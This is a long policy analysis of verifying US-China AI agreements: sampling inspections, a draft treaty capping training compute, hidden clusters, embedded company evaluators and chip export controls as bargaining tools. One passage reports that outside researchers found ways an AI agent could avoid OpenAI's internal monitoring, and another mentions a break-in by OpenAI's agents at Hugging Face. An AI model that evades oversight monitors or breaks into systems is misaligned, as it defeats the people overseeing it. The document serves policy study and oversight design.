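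- **Infrastructure.** A company claims that its chips are running finished models and not training new ones. With current methods, chips exchange far more data during training, so inspectors could put sensors on the cables between them or insist on cables too slow for training.

Inspectors can catch a false declaration by repeating a small random sample of the declared computing work. If a company secretly diverts 1% of that work to a forbidden purpose and inspectors repeat 300 randomly chosen pieces, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false piece (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). They need the company's code and data to repeat the work, so the check has to happen somewhere that keeps both secret.

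### What the Oxford report considers verifiable

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, describes a scheme with two parts. Ordinary data centres would contain simple equipment built only for verification. A separate data centre, which both countries had examined, would run the checks without revealing the underlying data. Inspectors might learn only whether a piece of work had passed or failed.

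Harack and colleagues assessed which agreements states could verify, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small data centres, that better methods would quickly reduce the computing power needed, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that treaties might have to cover even that work.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
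|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and answering emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Rules on what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

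The political limits in the first two rows arise because the giver must accept that the receiver might misuse what it gets. The fifth row matters most for limits on frontier AI. The change from "no" to "yes" depends on both governments making the effort and trusting a data centre that neither fully controls.

### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, regards superintelligence built with anything like today's methods as an extinction risk. In November 2025 its staff published the text of a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

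1. Nobody may train a model using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many, so the limit would stop frontier development altogether.
2. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
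3. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, must be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
4. Governments have 120 days to find and declare these groups. They must then update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.
5. Monitors follow every new chip from the factory to a declared site.
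6. If there is credible evidence of a violation, inspectors can demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country.

The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their top speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore be used for modest work, but a forbidden run would be impractically slow.

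The rule on challenge inspections has a serious flaw, because it would let either the United States or China veto an inspection of its own territory. An executive council must approve each inspection by consensus, and at first those two countries would be its only members. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state has no vote. A veto would still arouse suspicion, and the other country could turn to its own intelligence, but inspections would be hardest to get when a country had a violation to hide.

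The draft provides a process for settling disputes over a breach before anyone takes "protective actions". Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the offender's AI work. Keeping chips in known places would make them easier to disable.

Scher and colleagues also worry that a country might join, build up its chip industry and then leave. The council could therefore limit annual chip production, and it would have to consider the risk of withdrawal before approving any sale of chip-making equipment. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement.

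These penalties are necessary because suspending the same duty in return, as both sides did under New START, would work badly here. A government that answered a forbidden training run with one of its own would start the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. Withholding inspections would be less drastic, but it would leave both countries with less information when they most needed it.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their plan does not exist, and that the plan would give up the American lead in AI and could leak sensitive information. They suggest starting with confidence-building measures and adding stricter rules later.

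### How ready the tools are

Human inspectors are the most mature tool. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres as possible now, but notes that they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an assessment of the most demanding audits, which would combine short-notice visits, continuous monitoring for deception, and destroying sample chips to examine their insides. Neither the technology nor the organisations for such audits exist yet.

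The automated tools are at an earlier stage. In mid-2026 Amodo was building a pilot system on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips, with devices that copy network traffic so that inspectors can repeat parts of the work. Another company, Lucid Computing, was running a test site with racks of H100s, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results even when the tools fail. Such tests are more convincing than a developer's own demonstration, but a few racks are much smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

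Each government may also suspect the monitoring equipment itself. If American engineers design a recorder for Chinese data centres, Chinese officials will wonder what else it records, and Americans will have the same worry about a Chinese one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster without a processor that both sides must trust. The method yields raw evidence of how the chips were used, which someone must still check against the rules.

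Monitoring could eventually be built into the chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this would take two to five years if the mechanisms had to withstand a capable state that feared getting caught. The estimate dates from 2024, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since. They were more hopeful about adding such mechanisms to existing chips, which they thought might take one or two years if governments were already tracking those chips.

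### Equal visits and unequal exposure

Until automated tools are ready, the two countries would depend heavily on visits and would have to agree how many each must accept. Suppose one country has 40 large sites and the other has 10, and each has one site that is breaking the rules. If inspectors visit five randomly chosen sites in each country every year, they have a 12.5% chance (5/40) of visiting the violating site in the first country and a 50% chance (5/10) in the second.

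| Rule | Visits to the country with 40 sites | Visits to the country with 10 sites | Chance of reaching the violating site in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal visits | 5 | 5 | 12.5% and 50% |
| Equal coverage, same total | 8 | 2 | 20% and 20% |
| Equal coverage at the higher rate | 20 | 5 | 50% and 50% |

Even after three years of equal visits, inspectors would still be much more likely to have reached the violating site in the smaller country (88%) than in the larger one (33%). Any innocent site with secrets to protect would have the same chance of being visited, so the smaller country would reveal more about itself and learn less about its rival. The United States accepted a similar effect from the INF Treaty's equal quotas.

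Equal coverage gives sites in both countries the same chance of being inspected, but the larger country then has to receive four times as many foreign inspectors, which its politicians may find hard to defend. A government could also change the count by splitting one large site into several small ones. Counting chips would be better than counting buildings, since a site with 100,000 chips can do far more computation than one with 1,000. Both countries would then need accurate lists of chips, such as the register in Scher and colleagues' draft. That draft sets the same limit of 20 challenge inspections for every country, but the resulting imbalance in coverage would matter less because the draft also requires continuous monitoring of every declared cluster.

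Coe and Vaynman's model implies that even equal coverage may not suit both sides. A country that mixes military and commercial work in its data centres might accept 10% coverage but not 50%, while a rival with poor intelligence about those centres demands more.

### Inspection by a third party

An international body could use one published rule to choose sites to inspect in both countries, and tell each government only whether the other had complied. Neither country would then have to admit its rival's officials. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Besides visiting sites, it uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues.

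The IAEA can also carry out inspections where an ordinary treaty is politically impossible. Taiwan is not a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, but it admits the agency's inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips.

The comparison with the IAEA has limits. Its inspectors mostly visit countries without nuclear weapons, not the military sites of rival nuclear powers. They can weigh declared material and take samples that show what happened in a building. Inspectors could count chips in much the same way, but they could not tell by looking at a chip what it computed last month. An AI inspectorate would need records made at the time by equipment the host could not alter.

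A third party also has to keep the secrets it learns. Many of the people who understand frontier training have worked for companies in the United States or China, and both countries' intelligence services would try to recruit or plant inspectors, as the CIA did in Iraq. The central body in Scher and colleagues' draft would do little to keep one country's secrets from the other in any case, because it must pass everything it learns to both governments unfiltered. This helps each government judge the other for itself, but it gives up the main security advantage of using a third party.

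### What outside assessors learn inside AI companies

American companies have begun to admit outsiders. Xinhua reported that on 29 September 2026 President Trump and several technology executives signed a document on AI, which American media described as covering "internal and external review". Two weeks later Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, access similar to that of its own employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

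OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Access of this kind has revealed information missing from public documents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two researchers spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to watch its own AI agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. When their testing began, the system also did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended it to all such runs for its most capable models.

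In a separate review, METR examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, or pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but examples left out of the public version led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested (*Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

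These redactions hide details from the public but not from the assessors, so METR could read the withheld examples and take them into account in its published judgement. A Chinese government inspector would report to Beijing, so removing a passage from the public report would not keep the information from the Chinese government. Under the rules of managed access, an American company would have to hide its trade secrets from the inspector, who could not tell whether the company was hiding a trade secret or a violation. British and American visitors to Soviet biological laboratories faced the same problem.

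Rival inspectors are a harder case for other reasons too. METR doesn't sell a competing model and would lose its access and much of its reputation if it leaked, whereas a government inspector might be promoted for leaking. The findings would also be dangerous in a rival's hands. A list of ways to avoid OpenAI's monitoring helps OpenAI repair the system, but it could also help a foreign intelligence service attack it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) points out that competition over chips, commerce and military AI exposes any safety talks between the two countries to concerns about access and intent.

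The companies' experience somewhat supports using a third party. Anthropic and OpenAI did not quite agree to test each other's public models, as Hiscott and Hendrycks reported, but both later gave METR access to much more sensitive work. However, both companies operate under the same government and can enforce a contract with METR in court, while the United States and China have no comparable court.

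### Can inspections avoid becoming espionage?

Proposals usually address the fear of espionage by having inspectors check fewer things, but check them thoroughly. Amodo recommends that the parties agree on a few narrow claims to check and withhold everything else, including model weights, customer data and test questions. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors see training data only under supervision, with a record of what they opened, and would forbid them to remove data or storage devices. The inspected country could also reject individual inspectors.

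These rules protect files better than they protect knowledge. An experienced engineer who reads a rival's training code may remember a useful idea without copying a line. Automated checks reduce that risk, which is a good reason to develop them before demanding access to frontier laboratories. Governments could start by verifying claims that require little technical detail, such as the number of chips at a site.

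Military data centres are the hardest to open to inspection. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors there, but they admit that treating these sites differently could look unfair. It might also give a government an obvious place to put forbidden work. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI equipment away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors can see the chips and nothing else. This separation is easier to arrange for new data centres than for existing ones. It was not possible at Iraq's palaces.

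### Hidden sites

Random visits cannot reach undeclared sites. If there is a 30% chance that the violation is at an undeclared site, the chance that inspectors reach it falls from 50% to 35% in the smaller country and from 12.5% to about 9% in the larger one.

Scher and colleagues propose finding hidden sites through satellite images, electricity use, chip sales records and informers, who would receive asylum if they needed it. How well this works depends on the size of the site. The table combines their estimates with the time a hidden cluster would need for a forbidden training run, assuming the same speed per chip as in their calculation for 16 H100s. The last column shows the time for a run 100 times as large as the draft permits.

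| Hidden cluster, in H100s | How hard it would be to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Probably quite difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

On these figures, governments could not reliably enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because a cluster that they might never find could exceed it in a few months. They would have a much better chance of enforcing a limit of 10²⁶, since anyone breaking it within a year would need several thousand chips. The lower limit still has some value as a safety margin. If the dangerous level is really 10²⁶, a violator who secretly reaches 10²⁴ has done only 1% of the computation needed to get there. But a government that signed the lower limit should expect some violations to go undetected.

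### Rules that technology may overtake

Better training methods would weaken any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, after four years a developer could match today's 10²⁴-FLOP model with about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP (10²⁴/3⁴). The developer could complete that training in about nine days on sixteen H100s without breaking the rule on unmonitored chips.

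Under the draft, the head of the coalition's technical body could tighten the limit immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The draft would also ban research into more efficient training, which inspectors would check through interviews and American and Chinese auditors placed in selected organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such checks conceivable. A research ban is much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a small team could do the research on ordinary computers.

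The draft by Scher and colleagues also relies on an already dated judgement, made in August 2025, that finished models could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, in which models do much of the research themselves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to check what finished models are doing than whether anyone is training a new one.

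A government that proved its chips were running only finished models would reassure its rival much less if those models could be designing their successors. Amodo suggests checking instead that the model a company uses for its internal research is a specific one that has passed agreed tests. Inspectors could confirm which model was running without seeing its weights, but the two countries would first have to agree on the tests.

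## Offering or withholding AI chips in return for safety commitments

Inspections of AI laboratories would expose secrets on both sides, so each government would want something in return for admitting inspectors. China might want chips, since Chinese buyers keep obtaining restricted American ones despite the controls. The United States could sell China more chips, or rent out computing time on them, in return for safety rules or access to Chinese laboratories. It could also threaten to cut off supplies until China agrees. Either way, the two sides would be trading different kinds of concessions, as when China accepted audit inspections to keep its companies listed in New York. But the United States kept chip controls out of its AI talks with China in September 2026, and several American specialists want them to stay out.

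### Chip controls in December 2026

Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced AI chip that the United States licenses for sale to China. According to Egypt Independent, export controls (government limits on selling or renting such technology to foreign buyers) still bar the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

The Trump administration has already traded chip licences for money rather than safety commitments. In August 2025, it let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of advanced AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, having first asked for 20% (Bauerle Danzman, 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). It approved sales of the H200 that December. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the United States had got little in return and that China did not want the chips.

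Chinese orders for American chips have been weak, but they are a poor guide to what Chinese developers need. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December 2026, describes Beijing as trying to forgo American chips to become self-reliant. Lin of Alibaba, quoted in Egypt Independent, said that Chinese companies were "relatively stretched thin" while their American rivals put huge amounts of computing into research. In *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At about 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its supporting equipment, that would be roughly a million H100-generation chips.

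Chinese companies could also rent time on American chips they could not buy, using data centres in third countries. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to prevent this. Rhodium reports that the rule also requires licences for five more countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Eight days later the department put seven Southeast Asian entities on its Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

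The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen this happen before. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the AI dialogue with China, so his department now has a large say in both the controls and the talks, and could link them in bargaining if the president wanted it to.

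### Goldstein and Salib's proposed trade

The commitment that Americans most often discuss seeking in return for chips is "pacing", deliberately slowing the development of frontier AI so that safety work can keep up. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for it in September 2026. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes the usual objection, which is that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. Bessent said almost exactly this on 8 September.

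Critics dispute different parts of the argument. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) thinks people who fear that pacing would let China win misjudge China's capabilities, which suggests that the United States could slow down somewhat without a deal. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) accept that a deal is necessary but think China's answer depends on the terms. They argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that Chinese progress made collaboration the rational choice. Their article of 6 October 2026 adds a threat.

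1. China will refuse a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. An agreement for both countries to slow down equally would do just that, because the United States is ahead.
2. The United States must therefore be ready to "throttle" China, meaning to hold back its AI, chiefly by restricting chips and computing. Refusing a deal would then leave China worse off than it is today.
3. The United States would give up throttling in return for pacing by both countries. Given the first step, the deal would also have to leave China some way of drawing level.

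An example with invented numbers shows how these steps depend on one another. Suppose China values catching up at 10 points and permanent second place at 2, and expects to lose 1 point to accidents in a race.

| China's choice | Chance of drawing level | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
| Race with today's access to chips | 40% | 4.2 |
| Race under throttling | 15% | 2.2 |
| Deal that fixes it in second place | 0% | 2.0 |
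| Deal that lets it catch up later | 20% | 3.6 |

China would refuse the third option even under throttling. It would refuse the fourth today, because that option is worth 3.6 and racing is worth 4.2, but would accept it if the alternative were a throttled race. The threat of throttling works only if the offer is fairly generous and throttling would cut China's chance of drawing level by enough. If throttling reduced that chance only from 40% to 35%, racing would be worth 3.8 and China would still refuse the fourth option.

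Persuading China that the danger is real could have the same effect as throttling, probably with less risk of retaliation. If Chinese leaders came to expect 2 points of damage from a race instead of 1, racing with today's chips would be worth 3.2, and they would accept the catch-up deal without any threat.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to use the same controls to secure an American lead, which would give American companies time to slow down safely. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his September essay asked Washington to refuse China powerful chips and chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Amodei's plan requires the controls to stay in place, whereas Goldstein and Salib's requires the United States to be willing to lift them.

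The November rule resembles the threat without the offer, because the bureau explained it as a way to stop China evading existing limits and did not name anything China could do to have it relaxed. In China's disputes over audits and medical devices, a threat achieved more before a government carried it out. Bessent could still trade the rule away, but Beijing would first need to know what it would have to do in return.

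### Safety proposals without chips

Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a Washington think tank's paper from 10 September, asks for pacing talks without offering chips or threatening to withhold them. It proposed five results for the September dialogue:

- a "red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- a definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, narrow at first, that would justify slowing down
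- a regular working group of officials, scientists and companies on pacing
- a joint declaration that both countries should publish their research on alignment and control
- a statement by the two presidents on the danger of losing control of AI.

The two governments have since agreed on an incident channel, which is close to the first item, but have not published a definition of a threat or a plan for pacing.

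The paper relies on China's self-interest. The Communist Party's main aim is to stay in power, and it probably worries less about Chinese laboratories, which it believes it can control, than about an American company rushing out a dangerous model. The paper therefore recommends opening the talks with a technical briefing on the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In the terms of the table above, the briefing is meant to raise China's estimate of how bad a race would be. The Center also wants American laboratories to publish research on controlling AI even if China publishes nothing, partly because Chinese developers might build that research into the open models they give away.

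By then China had signalled two conditions through a post by its state broadcaster, CCTV: genuine security threats must be distinguished from "merely technological competition", and the United States must show that any rules also bind its own companies. The Center thinks the second condition is nearly met, since American officials already restrict some American releases more than Chinese ones and an Illinois law will require outside audits from January 2028. That reading is generous because the federal rules were still secret.

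Neither condition explicitly mentions chips, but the first could easily lead to talks about them because Beijing regards the chip controls as a competitive measure presented as a security measure. To avoid the subject, negotiators would have to define a threat without discussing whether Chinese computing power is one.

MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep export controls out of the dialogue. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* reaches a similar position from a more hawkish starting point. It recommends narrow talks alongside maximum pressure, because China is unlikely to accept safety rules that constrain its AI development. It notes that American and Soviet nuclear talks had produced nothing of substance before the Cuban Missile Crisis, but that the two countries signed a hotline agreement and a partial test ban within nine months of it. Chinese leaders have had no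 comparable scare, and if that is why they are unlikely to accept such rules, offering or withholding chips may not change their minds.

### Chips in return for monitors

The United States could also sell China chips in return for an agreement that both countries place monitors in each other's laboratories on the same terms. The chips would compensate China for accepting the monitors. This agreement would be easier to verify than a promise to develop AI responsibly, because both governments would know at once if a laboratory turned a monitor away.

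It would also divide the benefits and burdens unevenly among American companies. Nvidia would gain the sales, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have to admit monitors who report to Beijing. An American president might find it easier to offer chips in return for monitors in China only, but Chinese officials usually object to such unequal arrangements.

A bigger problem is that nobody can take chips back once they arrive. If China expelled the monitors a month after delivery, it would keep the chips for years. The United States could sell in instalments, say 20,000 chips a quarter for three years. China would stand to lose 220,000 chips by breaking the deal after the first delivery, but only 20,000 after the eleventh, when it would already have 220,000. Its incentive to comply would shrink with each delivery, much as cooperation unravels in a repeated game with a known last round. An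 open-ended sale would avoid this, provided that China still wanted American chips.

Offering chips as a reward also adds to the computing power that the agreement is supposed to limit. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that a deal for mutual restraint between AI rivals lasts only if a country whose rival has secretly pulled ahead can still respond before it is too late. More chips shorten the time available to respond. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so another 100,000 H200s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days, and monitors who visited once a month could miss the whole run.

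Renting is more promising on both counts. An American company that owned the data centre could cut off a Chinese customer within minutes if China broke its commitments, and could record how much computing the customer used. This would give the agreement a quick, easily reversed penalty, which is what lawyers want from a countermeasure. Rhodium examines a scenario in which Trump takes a transactional approach and steers Chinese demand to the large American cloud companies.

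The same features make renting chips unattractive to China. Its developers would have to run valuable models on a rival's machines, and an American president could cut off their access in a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs. Beijing would probably agree to rent only for work it did not consider vital, so losing access would do it little harm.

### Half-hearted safety work

Sheehan, who favours parallel action, objects to any trade of chips for safety commitments. Making advanced AI safe is a hard and constantly changing problem, and Sheehan thinks nobody makes progress on it without a real and lasting desire to solve it. A government that did safety work as a "half-hearted concession" to another country would do it badly. If Chinese officials want only looser chip controls from the dialogue, Sheehan thinks the Americans should walk away.

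The objection is strongest for evaluations. A tester who makes little effort to bring out a model's dangerous abilities will get low scores that make the model look safe. An American official could not easily tell a safe Chinese model from a badly tested one, so China could receive chips in return for results that falsely reassured the United States.

The argument is weaker for steps that outsiders can check. China admitted American audit inspectors reluctantly, but the inspectors could still tell whether they had access. China could likewise declare where its large clusters are even if it were entirely cynical about AI safety. Offering chips might therefore secure access and information, though it cannot secure good research. Sheehan's advice concerns a dialogue in which experts learn from each other, and a separate negotiation over inspections would not necessarily harm that dialogue.

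A Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary from May also rejects "chips for safety", and notes that the United States rejected such a deal in 2024. It adds that China has begun to invest more in AI safety on its own. The Shanghai AI Laboratory built evaluations for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results were similar to Anthropic's. Offering chips for safety work could then be not only wasteful but counterproductive, because Chinese officials who knew they could get chips for each new test would have a reason to postpone tests they had been planning anyway.

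### What China can make for itself

The value of the American offer of chips, and the force of the threat to withhold them, depend on how many good chips China can produce. Rhodium compares American computing power with all the computing power Chinese companies can use, at home or abroad, under a more transactional policy and under strict enforcement that also withdraws the H200 licences. The last column shows how much computing power Chinese companies would lose under strict enforcement compared with the transactional policy, as implied by Rhodium's ratios if the American total were the same under both.

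| | American lead under looser controls | American lead under strict enforcement | Computing China would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 times | 12 times | 42% |
| 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times | 71% |
| 2030, if it grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times | 40% |

On these estimates, the threat would be about as strong in 2030 as in 2027 if Chinese chip production grew quickly, and much stronger if it grew slowly. But a rival would worry less about losing 40% of its computing if it expected its own factories to replace it soon. Even under strict enforcement, fast growth would also leave China with a fifth as much computing as the United States, up from a twelfth in 2027. That would probably be enough to keep building capable models. If the United States intends to bargain, this is a reason to do so soon.

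Specialists disagree about how soon China will be able to do without American chips. The analyst Paul Triolo told Egypt Independent that Chinese developers could not get enough domestic chips because American restrictions also keep Chinese chipmakers from expanding. After visiting an AI conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues found that the shortage was real but that Chinese companies were adapting to it (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, reports that China's new machines for printing circuits are not ready for production, and that American and allied companies are speeding up the machines' development by continuing to service equipment in China. Servicing may be a better bargaining tool than chips because a supplier can stop and restart it, but offering it as a reward would help China become independent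 of American chips.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia argues that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American computing and that tighter controls only speed up its self-reliance. Chhabra, who had led the American team at the Geneva talks, argued the opposite in Senate testimony in December 2025. He said China would never let itself become addicted to American technology, because it wants to be independent of foreign suppliers while others depend on it. He warned against being trapped in a deal that obliged America to supply China.

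Beijing's weak orders for the H200 support Chhabra's view of the government's aims. But the smuggled and rented chips suggest that Chinese companies depend on American computing, whatever their government wants. An offer of chips would therefore appeal most to the companies, which do not decide whether China signs an agreement.

### How the threat looks from Beijing

Chinese officials already suspected that American talk of AI safety was a way to hold China back, and a threat to slow China's AI development could confirm that suspicion. The best evidence of the suspicion is the reaction to Amodei's essay. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry dismissed the essay as "fearmongering" and that Global Times called it a "Cold War script". State newspapers read it as a plan to hold Chinese companies back with export controls and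 then use the lead to write global rules without China.

In June and July, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had also said that development might have to slow down. Some mainstream Chinese media covered their statements, but the government did not respond. Unlike them, Amodei combined the proposal with chip controls and an attack on the Communist Party. Sheehan and Zhuang expect the party to focus on the attack whenever it accompanies such a proposal. The comparison is imperfect because Amodei's essay was also more prominent, but it suggests that Americans who want Beijing to consider slowing AI development should not combine the proposal with threats.

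Chinese experts interviewed by Qi (2026) in the Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* said that Americans who opposed a slowdown shared the aim of containing China with those who supported one. State media may select experts who agree with the official line, but the distrust also appears in private. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes a conversation in Beijing in which its writer reminded a Chinese counterpart that the superpowers had needed more than a decade to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban crisis, and the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

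Many Chinese specialists doubted Amodei's motives or thought the plan unworkable, as many Americans did, but Sheehan and Zhuang say these specialists didn't rule out slowing down. Some influential members of China's AI policy community said in conversation that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response. In mid-November, an article in the party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

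Goldstein and Salib could reply that pressure has not driven China away. Xi met Trump in Shenzhen four days after the November rule appeared, and the two still discussed AI. But accepting limits on its models would be a much bigger concession for China than attending a summit. Beijing would also want assurance that the United States would lift the controls if China paced its development.

That promise would be hard to make credible. Americans who believe the controls protect their country's lead would want to keep them even if China complied. Nanos and colleagues report that Congress is working on more chip legislation, and a president would need Congress's consent to trade away limits it had written into law. Rhodium expects the United States to commit to neither a deal nor full enforcement, because it fears Chinese retaliation and the influence of technology executives in the White House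 keeps shifting.
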